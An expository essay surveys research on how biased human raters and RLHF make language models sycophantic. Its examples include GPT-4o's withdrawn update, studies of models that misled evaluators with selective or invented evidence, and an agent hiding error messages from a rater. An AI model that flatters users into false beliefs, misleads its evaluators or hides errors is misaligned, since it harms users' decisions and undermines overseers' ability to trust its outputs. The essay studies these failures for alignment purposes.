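logit P(T given *x*) = logit *p* + log[P(*x* given T) / P(*x* given F)] + φ[*m*(T, *x*) − *m*(F, *x*)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The first two terms on the right are Bayes' rule, which adds the weight of the evidence to the prior belief. In the third term, *m* measures how attractive the subject finds each possibility, and φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility, measures how far attractiveness affects her reasoning. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule alone has a φ of zero. For a subject who would like the murder rate to have risen, the message "greater" is good news if it comes from True News and bad news if it comes from Fake News, so the bracket is positive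 and she trusts the message more than she should. After "less", the bracket is negative and she trusts the message too little.

Because the message is about her own median, the middle term is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. That also rules out several biases unrelated to wishes. Reacting too weakly or too strongly to evidence amounts to multiplying the middle term by some number, which leaves it at zero. People who cling to their first impression of the source do so equally after either message. Earlier experiments gave subjects partly informative good or bad news and checked whether they responded more to the good. Thaler counts three papers that found this and five that didn't, and he suggests that a general tendency to underreact to news had hidden the effect.

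He ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, 897 preferred one of the two main US parties. They judged messages that suited their party to be 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. Honest subjects would have shown no gap. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and it was larger among stronger partisans. A preregistered replication with new subjects a year later confirmed the main results.

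Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Subjects trusted messages that favoured their party 3.7 points more than messages about the neutral questions, and trusted messages that went against their party 4.8 points less. Their wishes made them too trusting of claims they liked as well as too suspicious of claims they disliked.

### Other explanations for the gap

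Subjects may have misunderstood what a median is. If they gave the average of their belief instead, the two messages would not be equally likely for anyone whose belief was lopsided. Thaler therefore looked separately at the guesses, about a third of them, that lay exactly halfway between the subject's own upper and lower bounds, and found a similar gap.

Half of the subjects made a second guess after the message, and they followed party-friendly messages more often than unfriendly ones. This difference disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message, so people seem to have changed their guesses because they found the welcome message more credible. Subjects who were only cheering for their party, without believing what they said, could already have done so with their first guess and would have had no reason to move further.

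The first guess may also have been hasty, and a second look may have brought out a more partisan belief that the subject had held all along. This explanation is harder to exclude. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about good news, since they spent 14.6 seconds on party-friendly messages and 14.8 on unfriendly ones. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't eliminate it.

The subjects also trusted false messages more than true ones on political topics, by 6 points, but not on neutral topics. A true message always points from the subject's guess towards the correct answer, and a false one points away from it. If her guess is too high because she wants a high answer, she will be pleased to read "greater", which is false. Thaler designed the messages so that nothing the subjects knew about a topic could help them spot a false one. Such knowledge does help in ordinary judgments,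 so the result doesn't mean that people generally believe lies over truths.

### How a small motive looks like a different prior

The formula also shows why the older experiments were ambiguous. It adds the prior belief, the evidence and the motive together, so someone who observes only the final belief can't tell how much came from each.

Thaler's average gap corresponds to quite a small motive. If trust in welcome and unwelcome messages was spread evenly around the overall average of 57%, a welcome message multiplied the odds of True News by about 1.2 and an unwelcome one divided them by the same amount. Suppose the founder whose partner misinformed her about the lease dreads bad news just as strongly. Reading "nine months" should raise her belief in a lease from 10% to 31%, but her dread divides the odds by 1.2 and leaves her at 27%. A founder without that dread who began at 8.5% would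 also end at 27%. Nobody could use their final beliefs, much less a thumbs-down, to tell which founder dreaded the news.

### Flattery, arguing and realistic evidence

People may accept a welcome answer simply because they don't examine it closely. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) tested this with students in Berlin, who took an intelligence test and then guessed their rank in a group of five. A second player, the sender, knew the rank and had to send a range that included it, such as "1, 2 or 3". In the crucial version, the sender earned more money the closer the guess was to 1, the best rank, and the student knew this. A sender who saw a 1 would do best to say exactly that, so a careful student should read "1, 2 or 3" as a 3. Other students did the same task with a rank that had no meaning.

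Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the sceptical reading. The average was 0.58 for the meaningless rank but only 0.47 when scepticism meant accepting a poor result on the intelligence test. In another pair of versions, the sender wanted a guess close to 5, which made the sceptical reading flattering. The averages were then 0.64 for the meaningless rank and 0.69 for the student's own rank, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students could see through a vague message about their intelligence, but they did so less often when the sceptical reading was unflattering. Hagenbach and Saucet had also asked the students what rank they expected, and found that confident students sticking to their expectations did not explain the result.

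Like a sycophantic model, the sender does better when the other person believes something pleasant. The comparison is imperfect because the senders didn't know that the number had anything to do with intelligence. Still, the students knew exactly how the sender profited from their optimism, a clear warning that chatbot users rarely have.

These experiments are precise because their messages are artificial. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that people seldom receive real political information as a statement that the truth lies above or below their guess. They tested for motives with realistic arguments about US ballot propositions. Their test relies on the principle that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect an honest reasoner's final belief. If people want their party to be right, learning its position before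 they read the arguments should affect how they interpret them, which learning it afterwards can't do.

Little and Nunnari found that endorsements from people's own party strongly influenced how they said they would vote, but the influence was no stronger when the endorsement came first. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were more likely to support it than those arguing against, by about 7% among people who learned their side only after reading the information and by nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start.

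This doesn't directly contradict Thaler's result, because the order test detects only motives that the new information triggers, and a person who already cares about the death penalty has that motive from the start. But it suggests that a 9-point gap in trust may not carry over to ordinary political reading, and that people's situation matters as much as their loyalties. A user who has spent ten messages defending a business plan is closer to the people in the second experiment than a contractor who is only comparing two answers, and would probably be a less reliable judge of an answer that criticises the plan.

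### Accuracy on unwelcome truths

A developer may care less about why verdicts are biased than about how often they are wrong. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, using a news quiz for 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each question had two possible answers, and on every political topic the correct answers were balanced between the two sides. One UK question was whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the population. They don't, which is an unwelcome answer for someone who believes there are too many Muslim immigrants.

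People were right 18 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their views. When it didn't, they were right only 40.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The questions were deliberately hard, and Cefala and colleagues note that easier quizzes have produced smaller gaps. In a second round, participants saw a hint that was correct 75% of the time. They were less willing to give up their own answer for the hint when their answer matched their views, whether it was right or wrong.

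Choosing more capable raters would improve accuracy but might not reduce the bias. People with higher intelligence scores or more education did better on both unwelcome and welcome truths, and the gap between the two hardly changed overall. On science and public health questions, more educated people showed a larger gap.

Despite its title, the study doesn't separate motives from honest prior beliefs. Cefala and colleagues acknowledge that the two have the same effects in their model. Someone who has read for years that immigration is out of control may honestly overestimate the number of Muslims. The quiz measures the combined error from motives and mistaken beliefs, which is possible only because the researchers knew the correct answers.

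### Detecting a motive without learning the truth

Thaler's 9-point gap, by contrast, can be calculated without the correct answers. He needed them to make the messages true or false and to pay his subjects, but the gap compares only how much people trusted welcome and unwelcome messages. A developer could use the same method to find which topics distort raters' judgment. It might ask founders for their median estimates of how many months their money will last, tell each that the true figure is higher or lower, and see which message they trust more.

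The result would describe the founders only as a group, because a single founder might distrust "lower" because she dreads it, because she gave her median carelessly, or because she happened to pick a low number on the scale. The developer would also have to guess in advance what the founders want. Thaler describes his experiment as a joint test of whether people reason from motives and whether he had assigned those motives correctly. If half the founders hoped for a short figure and half for a long one, their biases could cancel out and the test would find nothing. The test also cannot distinguish a strong wish from a strong tendency to give in to wishes, since the formula multiplies the two.

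Knowing why a rater rejected an answer still wouldn't show whether the answer was true. Some of the unwelcome messages in Thaler's experiment came from Fake News, and the subjects who distrusted them were right, whatever their reasons. Correcting for the motive wouldn't be enough either for the founder who dreads bad news. Her belief in "nine months" would rise only from 27% to 31%, so she would still reject a true answer.

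## How a dislike of inconvenient truths passes into the trained model

The biases in these experiments are modest, but training can turn a modest bias in raters' verdicts into a large one in a model's answers. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and an answer earns a reward of 1 for being true and 1.5 for being welcome. For a founder who leases her equipment, "nine months" is true but inconvenient and earns 1, while "eighteen months" is false but welcome and earns 1.5. With this difference of 0.5, raters like her prefer the false answer 62% of the time.

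Reinforcement learning can exaggerate that preference, because it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*t* × reward). Here *t* is 1/β, and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, so a smaller penalty favours high-reward answers more strongly. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the false answer 62% of the time at *t* = 1, matching the raters' preference. That share rises to 88% at *t* = 4 and 99% at *t* = 10.

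Developers who looked only at average accuracy could miss this. Suppose half the founders lease their equipment and half bought it, and the accounts show which each founder did. For those who bought it, "eighteen months" is both true and welcome and earns 2.5, while "nine months" earns nothing, so a tilt of 4 makes the model right almost every time. The model's accuracy over all founders rises from 50% to 56%, even though its accuracy for those who lease falls from 50% to 12%.

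### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training has this effect. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a prompt containing such a belief, let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let *r* be the answer's reward. Then

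change in the probability of agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(*tr*)) / *Z*

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. It is taken over the answers the starting model would give, and *Z* is the average of e^(*tr*) over the same answers. Training therefore increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement and e^(*tr*) have positive covariance over those answers.

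Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀), where *p* is the starting probability of agreement and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(*tr*) among agreeing and correcting answers. If the founder says she thinks she has eighteen months, *m*₁ is e⁶, or about 403, and *m*₀ is e⁴, or about 55. Dividing the covariance by *Z*, which is 229, gives a rise of 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%.

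The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. If it agreed with the founder 1% of the time, the same tilt would raise that only to 7%. This protection depends on how the model answers after reading the user's opinion, so a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but less reliably when the user disagrees is still exposed to the tilt.

For a weak tilt, e^(*tr*) is close to 1 + *tr*, so training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. With a stronger tilt, rare answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually tactful and clear, earns 5. The corrections average only 0.5, so training with a weak tilt increases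 agreement. At a tilt of 1, however, *m*₀ is 15.7 and *m*₁ is 2.7, so training reduces agreement. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make training increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

### How raters' choices produce the gap

The mean reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. To measure labeller bias, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair and average them over the pairs the starting model would produce. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the mean reward gap. In the founder's case, odds of 62 to 38 have a logarithm of about 0.5, which is the difference between the two answers' rewards. If no set of rewards fits the choices exactly, a positive bias still guarantees a positive gap if the bias is large enough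 compared with the misfit.

Counting how often agreement wins can give the wrong idea of which answers the reward model scores higher on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that raters choose it over a correction only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.16, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

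Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not help either, because the bias is towards whatever the person asking believes. A reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with the asker, whether that person supports or opposes a policy.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Some raters may like a supportive answer even if they don't share the user's belief, and may know that the correction is true. Others may share the user's mistaken belief and think the correction is wrong. Both reasons produce the same positive bias, so the measure shows that raters reward false agreement but not why.

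If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on such ratings become more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to worry more about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users than about comparisons by contractors.

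### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above factual answers. They took questions from trivia and common-misconception tests and either added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's position in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. Public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user scored higher on average. This share was similar for all the reward models, including the larger ones.

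The gap also predicted how optimization would change sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

On most prompts, then, the reward models favoured correction, and optimizing for their scores made answers more truthful. The 30–40% is also only a rough estimate. Instructions to agree or to correct can change an answer's warmth and confidence as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. One prompt they display asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief.

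### Sycophancy in deployed models

Researchers had linked sycophancy to raters' preferences before anyone derived the formula. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing for a reward model's score sometimes made answers less truthful.

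Those assistants are now several generations old, but Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report a similar pattern in 13 saved versions of open models. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training teaches models to imitate example answers as well as training them on preferences, so this comparison doesn't show that raters alone are responsible. Yao and colleagues also describe a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin.

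OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case in a commercial product. Four days after the release, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its fuller account, OpenAI added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

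According to that account, the problem may have come from several changes that had each looked beneficial. Together they weakened the company's main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the new reward for thumbs-up reactions probably made things worse. The founder's example shows how much a weaker reward for truth can matter. If truth earned 2 instead of 1, "nine months" would beat "eighteen months" by 0.5, and a tilt of 4 would make the true answer 88% of the output. Halving the reward for truth would make the false answer 88% instead, even though raters like welcome answers no more than before.

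OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as its training. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none that it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The company later called that decision "the wrong call". If users approve of flattery, their approval isn't an independent check on a model trained to get that approval.

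### Users' trust in flattering models

For some time, few researchers studied how people judge sycophantic answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers measured sycophancy in five main ways without evaluating how people perceived it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, have since measured how often models flatter people and how people respond.

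Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models took the author's side 51% of the time.

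Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic models' answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted those models 6–9% more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use them again. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

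The quality ratings matter most for training, because they resemble the verdicts that a reward model learns from. A developer who treated them as evidence of accuracy would reward the model that made people surer of themselves. But Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, and nobody had a record of who was at fault in the participants' conflicts. Reddit's verdicts come from people with no stake in the quarrel, but they are still opinions. The experiments also lacked a neutral model, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. They therefore measured a preference for endorsement over criticism, some of which may reflect a dislike of criticism.

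Later figures from Anthropic suggest that the problem varies a good deal by subject. In 2026 the company used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison. A developer can seldom check whether the user is right on these two subjects. The classifier checked for such things as a willingness to push back, so its percentages aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' figures.

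### Inconsistent raters

Biases other than the one towards agreement also remain after averaging. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some raters gave very different scores to prompts that meant the same thing. One rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

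The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest, which suggests that such inconsistency isn't random and won't cancel out over many raters. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, but it wouldn't be expected to move the average in one direction. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

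Shared working conditions could also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress from long exposure to disturbing material may change which answers raters prefer. If raters are under the same stress, high agreement among them wouldn't rule out this bias. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but there is no evidence yet that the bias affects any particular model.

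Filtering for consistency wouldn't solve the founder's problem. Someone who rejects every piece of bad news is consistent, so the filter would keep her and might remove a colleague who sometimes accepts it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filtering would produce better reward models.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead

A model can also win approval for a false answer by making it more convincing, even if the rater has no wish to believe it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training teaches models to do this. Their model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and earned more if they were right.

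After a model was trained with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. That share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was designed for the task, and by 18.3 points in a programming experiment. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

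Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later described serious bugs in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The program cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

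Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the shortened stories and again hid the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the bugs may not explain every detail of the original result. They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

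Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But the paper hadn't mentioned these limits and had presented the training as standard. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of what normal training does to a model that can find the right answer, though they are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the facts, as when a contractor rates the founder's forecast without seeing the lease. The judge can then reward the model only for arguing persuasively, not for being right. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the danger is clearer when the approval comes from users than from paid annotators.

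### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to stop training from increasing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = (1/*t*) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if this is negative. Of all the trained models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. For the founder who leases her equipment, λ is 0.5. "Eighteen months" drops from 1.5 to 1, level with "nine months", and the model goes back to giving each answer half the time. The penalty prevents training from making matters worse, but half the answers are still false.

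Shapira and colleagues didn't test this penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. They also warn that a program for detecting agreement will make mistakes, since users often imply their opinions without stating them, and that training may exploit those mistakes.

Even a perfect detector would treat agreement with true and false beliefs alike, because *A* records only whether the answer endorses the user's belief. Agreement with true beliefs is not penalized because the formula applies the penalty only to prompts that someone has marked as containing a false belief. In the experiments, the marks came from quiz questions with known answers.

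A developer without such marks could penalize agreement on every prompt. This might help if raters still gave some weight to truth and the developer knew how much they valued a welcome answer. With the founders' rewards, a penalty of 1.5 would exactly cancel the extra reward for a welcome answer, leaving the true answer ahead by 1 whether the company leased or bought. A penalty of 3 would be too large, and founders who bought their equipment and correctly say they have eighteen months would be told "nine months" 88% of the time.

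An answer can also be welcome without agreeing with the user. A founder who fears she has only nine months left may hope to be contradicted. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The answer contradicts the user's words but still flatters her, so a penalty on literal agreement would miss it.

If the accounts list only "equipment", the model receives the same question from both kinds of founder and can't vary its answer to suit the facts. A penalty on every prompt therefore can't be right for both. To decide whether to penalize agreement with "eighteen months", the developer would have to find out who owns the equipment.

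## Why approval alone cannot tell the two cases apart

A developer who can't look up the lease might hope to infer who owns the equipment from raters' verdicts, given enough of them. A short argument implies that no number of verdicts would be enough:

1. The learner sees only verdicts.
2. For any raters who reject some inconvenient truths, there are possible raters without that bias, and a different set of facts, that would yield the same verdicts.
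3. A learner that receives identical data must reach identical conclusions.

No learner, whether a reward model or a statistician, can therefore tell from verdicts alone whether raters rejected an answer because it was wrong or because it was true but inconvenient. This conclusion follows from the premises, so a method can avoid it only by making one of them false. Several methods do, but each relies on an assumption that the verdicts can't confirm.

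### Two explanations for 60% approval

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about company accounts and gets 800 right. Its raters accept three quarters of the true answers and none of the false ones, or 600 in all. A second model gets only 600 right, and its raters accept exactly those. Both developers see 60% approval, even though half of the first model's 400 rejected answers are true and all of the second model's are false.

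If raters accept no false answers, the approval rate equals the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of true answers that raters accept. A 60% approval rate is therefore consistent with any accuracy from 60% to 100%. Collecting more verdicts would measure the approval rate more precisely but would not narrow that range.

Machine-learning researchers know this problem from other kinds of data. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. The share of patients with a diagnosis equals the share who are ill multiplied by the share of ill patients who get diagnosed, so knowing one of these factors is enough to calculate the other. Without outside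 information, the share of ill patients who get diagnosed is non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the same point about missing labels in general.

Raters who dislike bad news don't reject true answers at random. Most methods in this field, however, assume that every positive case has the same chance of receiving a label. Under that assumption, ranking cases by their chance of having a label also ranks them by their chance of being positive. Here that ranking is unreliable, because a well-documented "nine months" can win less approval than a doubtful "eighteen months". Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker assumption, that positive cases are less likely to get a label the more they resemble negative ones. This fits diseases with faint symptoms better than it fits unwelcome news, which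 can be clearly true.

Other methods attribute as many missing labels as possible to poor labelling rather than a shortage of positive cases. If the developer applied that rule to the 60% figure alone, they would conclude that the model is always right.

### A biased user and her unbiased double

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the second premise for a bandit problem, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. In each round she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates her beliefs after seeing the result. An observer sees her choices but not the results.

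A user with a fixed bias misperceives some results, whatever she currently believes. She sees a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

Her choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed with probability ν. Both users begin with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to make any given first choice. Whichever option they choose, each perceives a success with probability ν, so they are equally likely to hold any given belief in the second round and to make any given second choice. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

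In one simulation by Biechy and colleagues, *u* was 0.75 and *v* was 0.15, so four options with true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% seemed to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. The researchers trained classifiers on up to 800 choices per user to identify the biased user, and the classifiers were right half the time, no better than chance. The theorem implies that no method can do better. An observer who starts out thinking a user is 50% likely to be biased will still think so after any number of choices.

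The bias can also be severe. Another simulated user had a *u* of 0.3 and a *v* of 0.8, so she usually mistook successes for failures and failures for successes. She came to favour the worst options, and her choices matched those of an unbiased user for whom those options were the best.

Applying this result to raters extends it beyond the setting Biechy and colleagues studied, where the user learns from the results of her own choices and the observer never sees what she perceives. A developer, by contrast, sees raters' approval directly. But the formula still applies if μ is the model's accuracy and ν is its approval rate. With μ at 80%, *u* at 0.75 and *v* at 0, the approval rate is 60%, as in the earlier example. The extension's weakest assumption is that *u* and *v* stay fixed, since people's biases vary with the topic and their existing beliefs. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether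 passive observation can identify a bias that depends on beliefs.

### Exposing a bias by experiment

An observer who can change the conditions sees more than ordinary verdicts, so the first premise no longer holds. Biechy and colleagues show that changing the conditions can expose confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to notice every success but overlook more failures as confidence grows. A user with this bias can stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, such users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

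The observer can reveal this bias by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user learns that the option is bad and stops choosing it, while a confident user with confirmation bias sees most of the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues measured the difference between the two users' choices on a scale from 0 (identical choice probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). The difference reached 0.9 after 16 rounds when the observer could force the user's choices, and after 27 rounds when the observer had to wait for the user to choose an option before making it fail.

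The experiment can fail completely to detect a fixed bias. If *v* is 0, the biased user sees every forced failure as a failure and reacts just as the unbiased user does. The raters in the 60% example have this kind of bias. They would reject every planted false answer, as perfect raters would, so the experiment would not reveal their bias. If *v* is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out by how much.

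Going by the formula, planting true answers would be a better experiment for these raters. They would reject a quarter of the planted answers, while perfect raters would reject none. The developer would need to know some true answers in advance, including inconvenient ones.

Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and they say nobody should fabricate outcomes. Gentler experiments exist, such as Thaler's, but they have to avoid a problem that Tappin and colleagues identified. An experiment meant to change what people want to believe can also change what they have good reason to believe. For instance, a developer might compare a founder's verdict on her own company with her verdict on a stranger's, but the founder also knows more about her own company.

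### Verdicts on what raters can't see

Raters often judge an answer without seeing everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what can be learned from raters' comparisons in this situation. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what she can't see and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. They also assume that her choices follow the same logistic formula that reward models use. If she saw everything, enough comparisons would determine how much she valued every outcome, up to an added constant. When some information is hidden from her, comparisons may determine only averages of those values.

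Suppose a rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the equipment is leased. Let *L* be how much she values the answer "nine months" if it is leased, and *P* how much she values it if the company bought the equipment. Her verdicts depend only on the weighted average of these values, 0.1*L* + 0.9*P*. A rater who cares about truth might have an *L* of 1 and a *P* of 0, which gives an average of 0.1. Another rater might have an *L* of −8 and a *P* of 1, which gives the same average, although she likes the answer only when it is false. If both hold the same belief about the lease and value every other answer equally, their verdicts will have the same probabilities.

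Lang and colleagues' theorem covers the general case. Write *G* for the list of true values and **B** for the table of beliefs, which has a row for each thing the rater might see and gives the probability she then assigns to each outcome. Another list of values fits the same feedback exactly when it has the form

*G* + *G*′ + *c*, where **B***G*′ = 0

Here *c* is a constant, and *G*′ must be a change that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible changes *G*′ the ambiguity. In the lease example, one such change subtracts 9 from *L* and adds 1 to *P*. The two adjustments cancel out because 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

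This ambiguity remains even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes. In one of the researchers' examples, an AI agent installs software and can choose to hide any error messages. If the installation succeeds, the rater sees the same result whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Her feedback therefore determines only the average value of these two cases, and some pairs of values with that average would encourage the agent to hide errors.

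If some accounts stated the lease terms, the developer could use the rater's verdicts on those accounts to determine *L* and *P* separately. But the developer would have to assume that the rater values the answer the same way when the terms are hidden.

Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary training, which assumes raters see everything, never produced the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view produced it in three of the four versions, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

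### What a model of raters' beliefs can restore

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a later paper by Lang and Forré (2025), describes raters' judgments in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. A rater cares about each feature to some degree, and she scores a program by the features she thinks it has. If the developer knows which features she thinks each program has, each score becomes a linear equation whose unknowns are how much she cares about each feature.

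Suppose a rater gives 3 points for a valid program and takes off 5 for a security flaw. She misses the flaw in one valid program and scores it 3. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores don't depend on how she feels about flaws, and the same scores would fit a rater who wanted more flaws. But suppose she notices the flaw in a second valid program and scores it −2. From the difference between the two scores, the developer can infer that she takes off 5 points for a flaw and that the first program should also have scored −2, even though she is still wrong about that program.

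Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the true features of every possible output are a weighted combination of feature lists the rater has attributed to outputs she has seen. A rater can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, as long as her beliefs are varied enough and the developer knows what they are.

When raters dislike bad news, the developer could use the method to separate how much the raters care about truth from how much they care about comfort, and then keep only the reward for truth. But to apply that reward to "nine months", the developer must know whether the answer is true, and the method does not provide that information. Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows which features each output has, just as the developer in the code example had to know about the flaw that the rater missed.

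Nobody knows raters' beliefs exactly, so it matters how much an approximate model of them would distort the values inferred from their ratings. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred values, but to get this result they had to place the error on exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition which many natural biases satisfy, the expected squared error in the values is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Simulations and recordings of people playing a simple spacecraft-landing game agreed with the second result.

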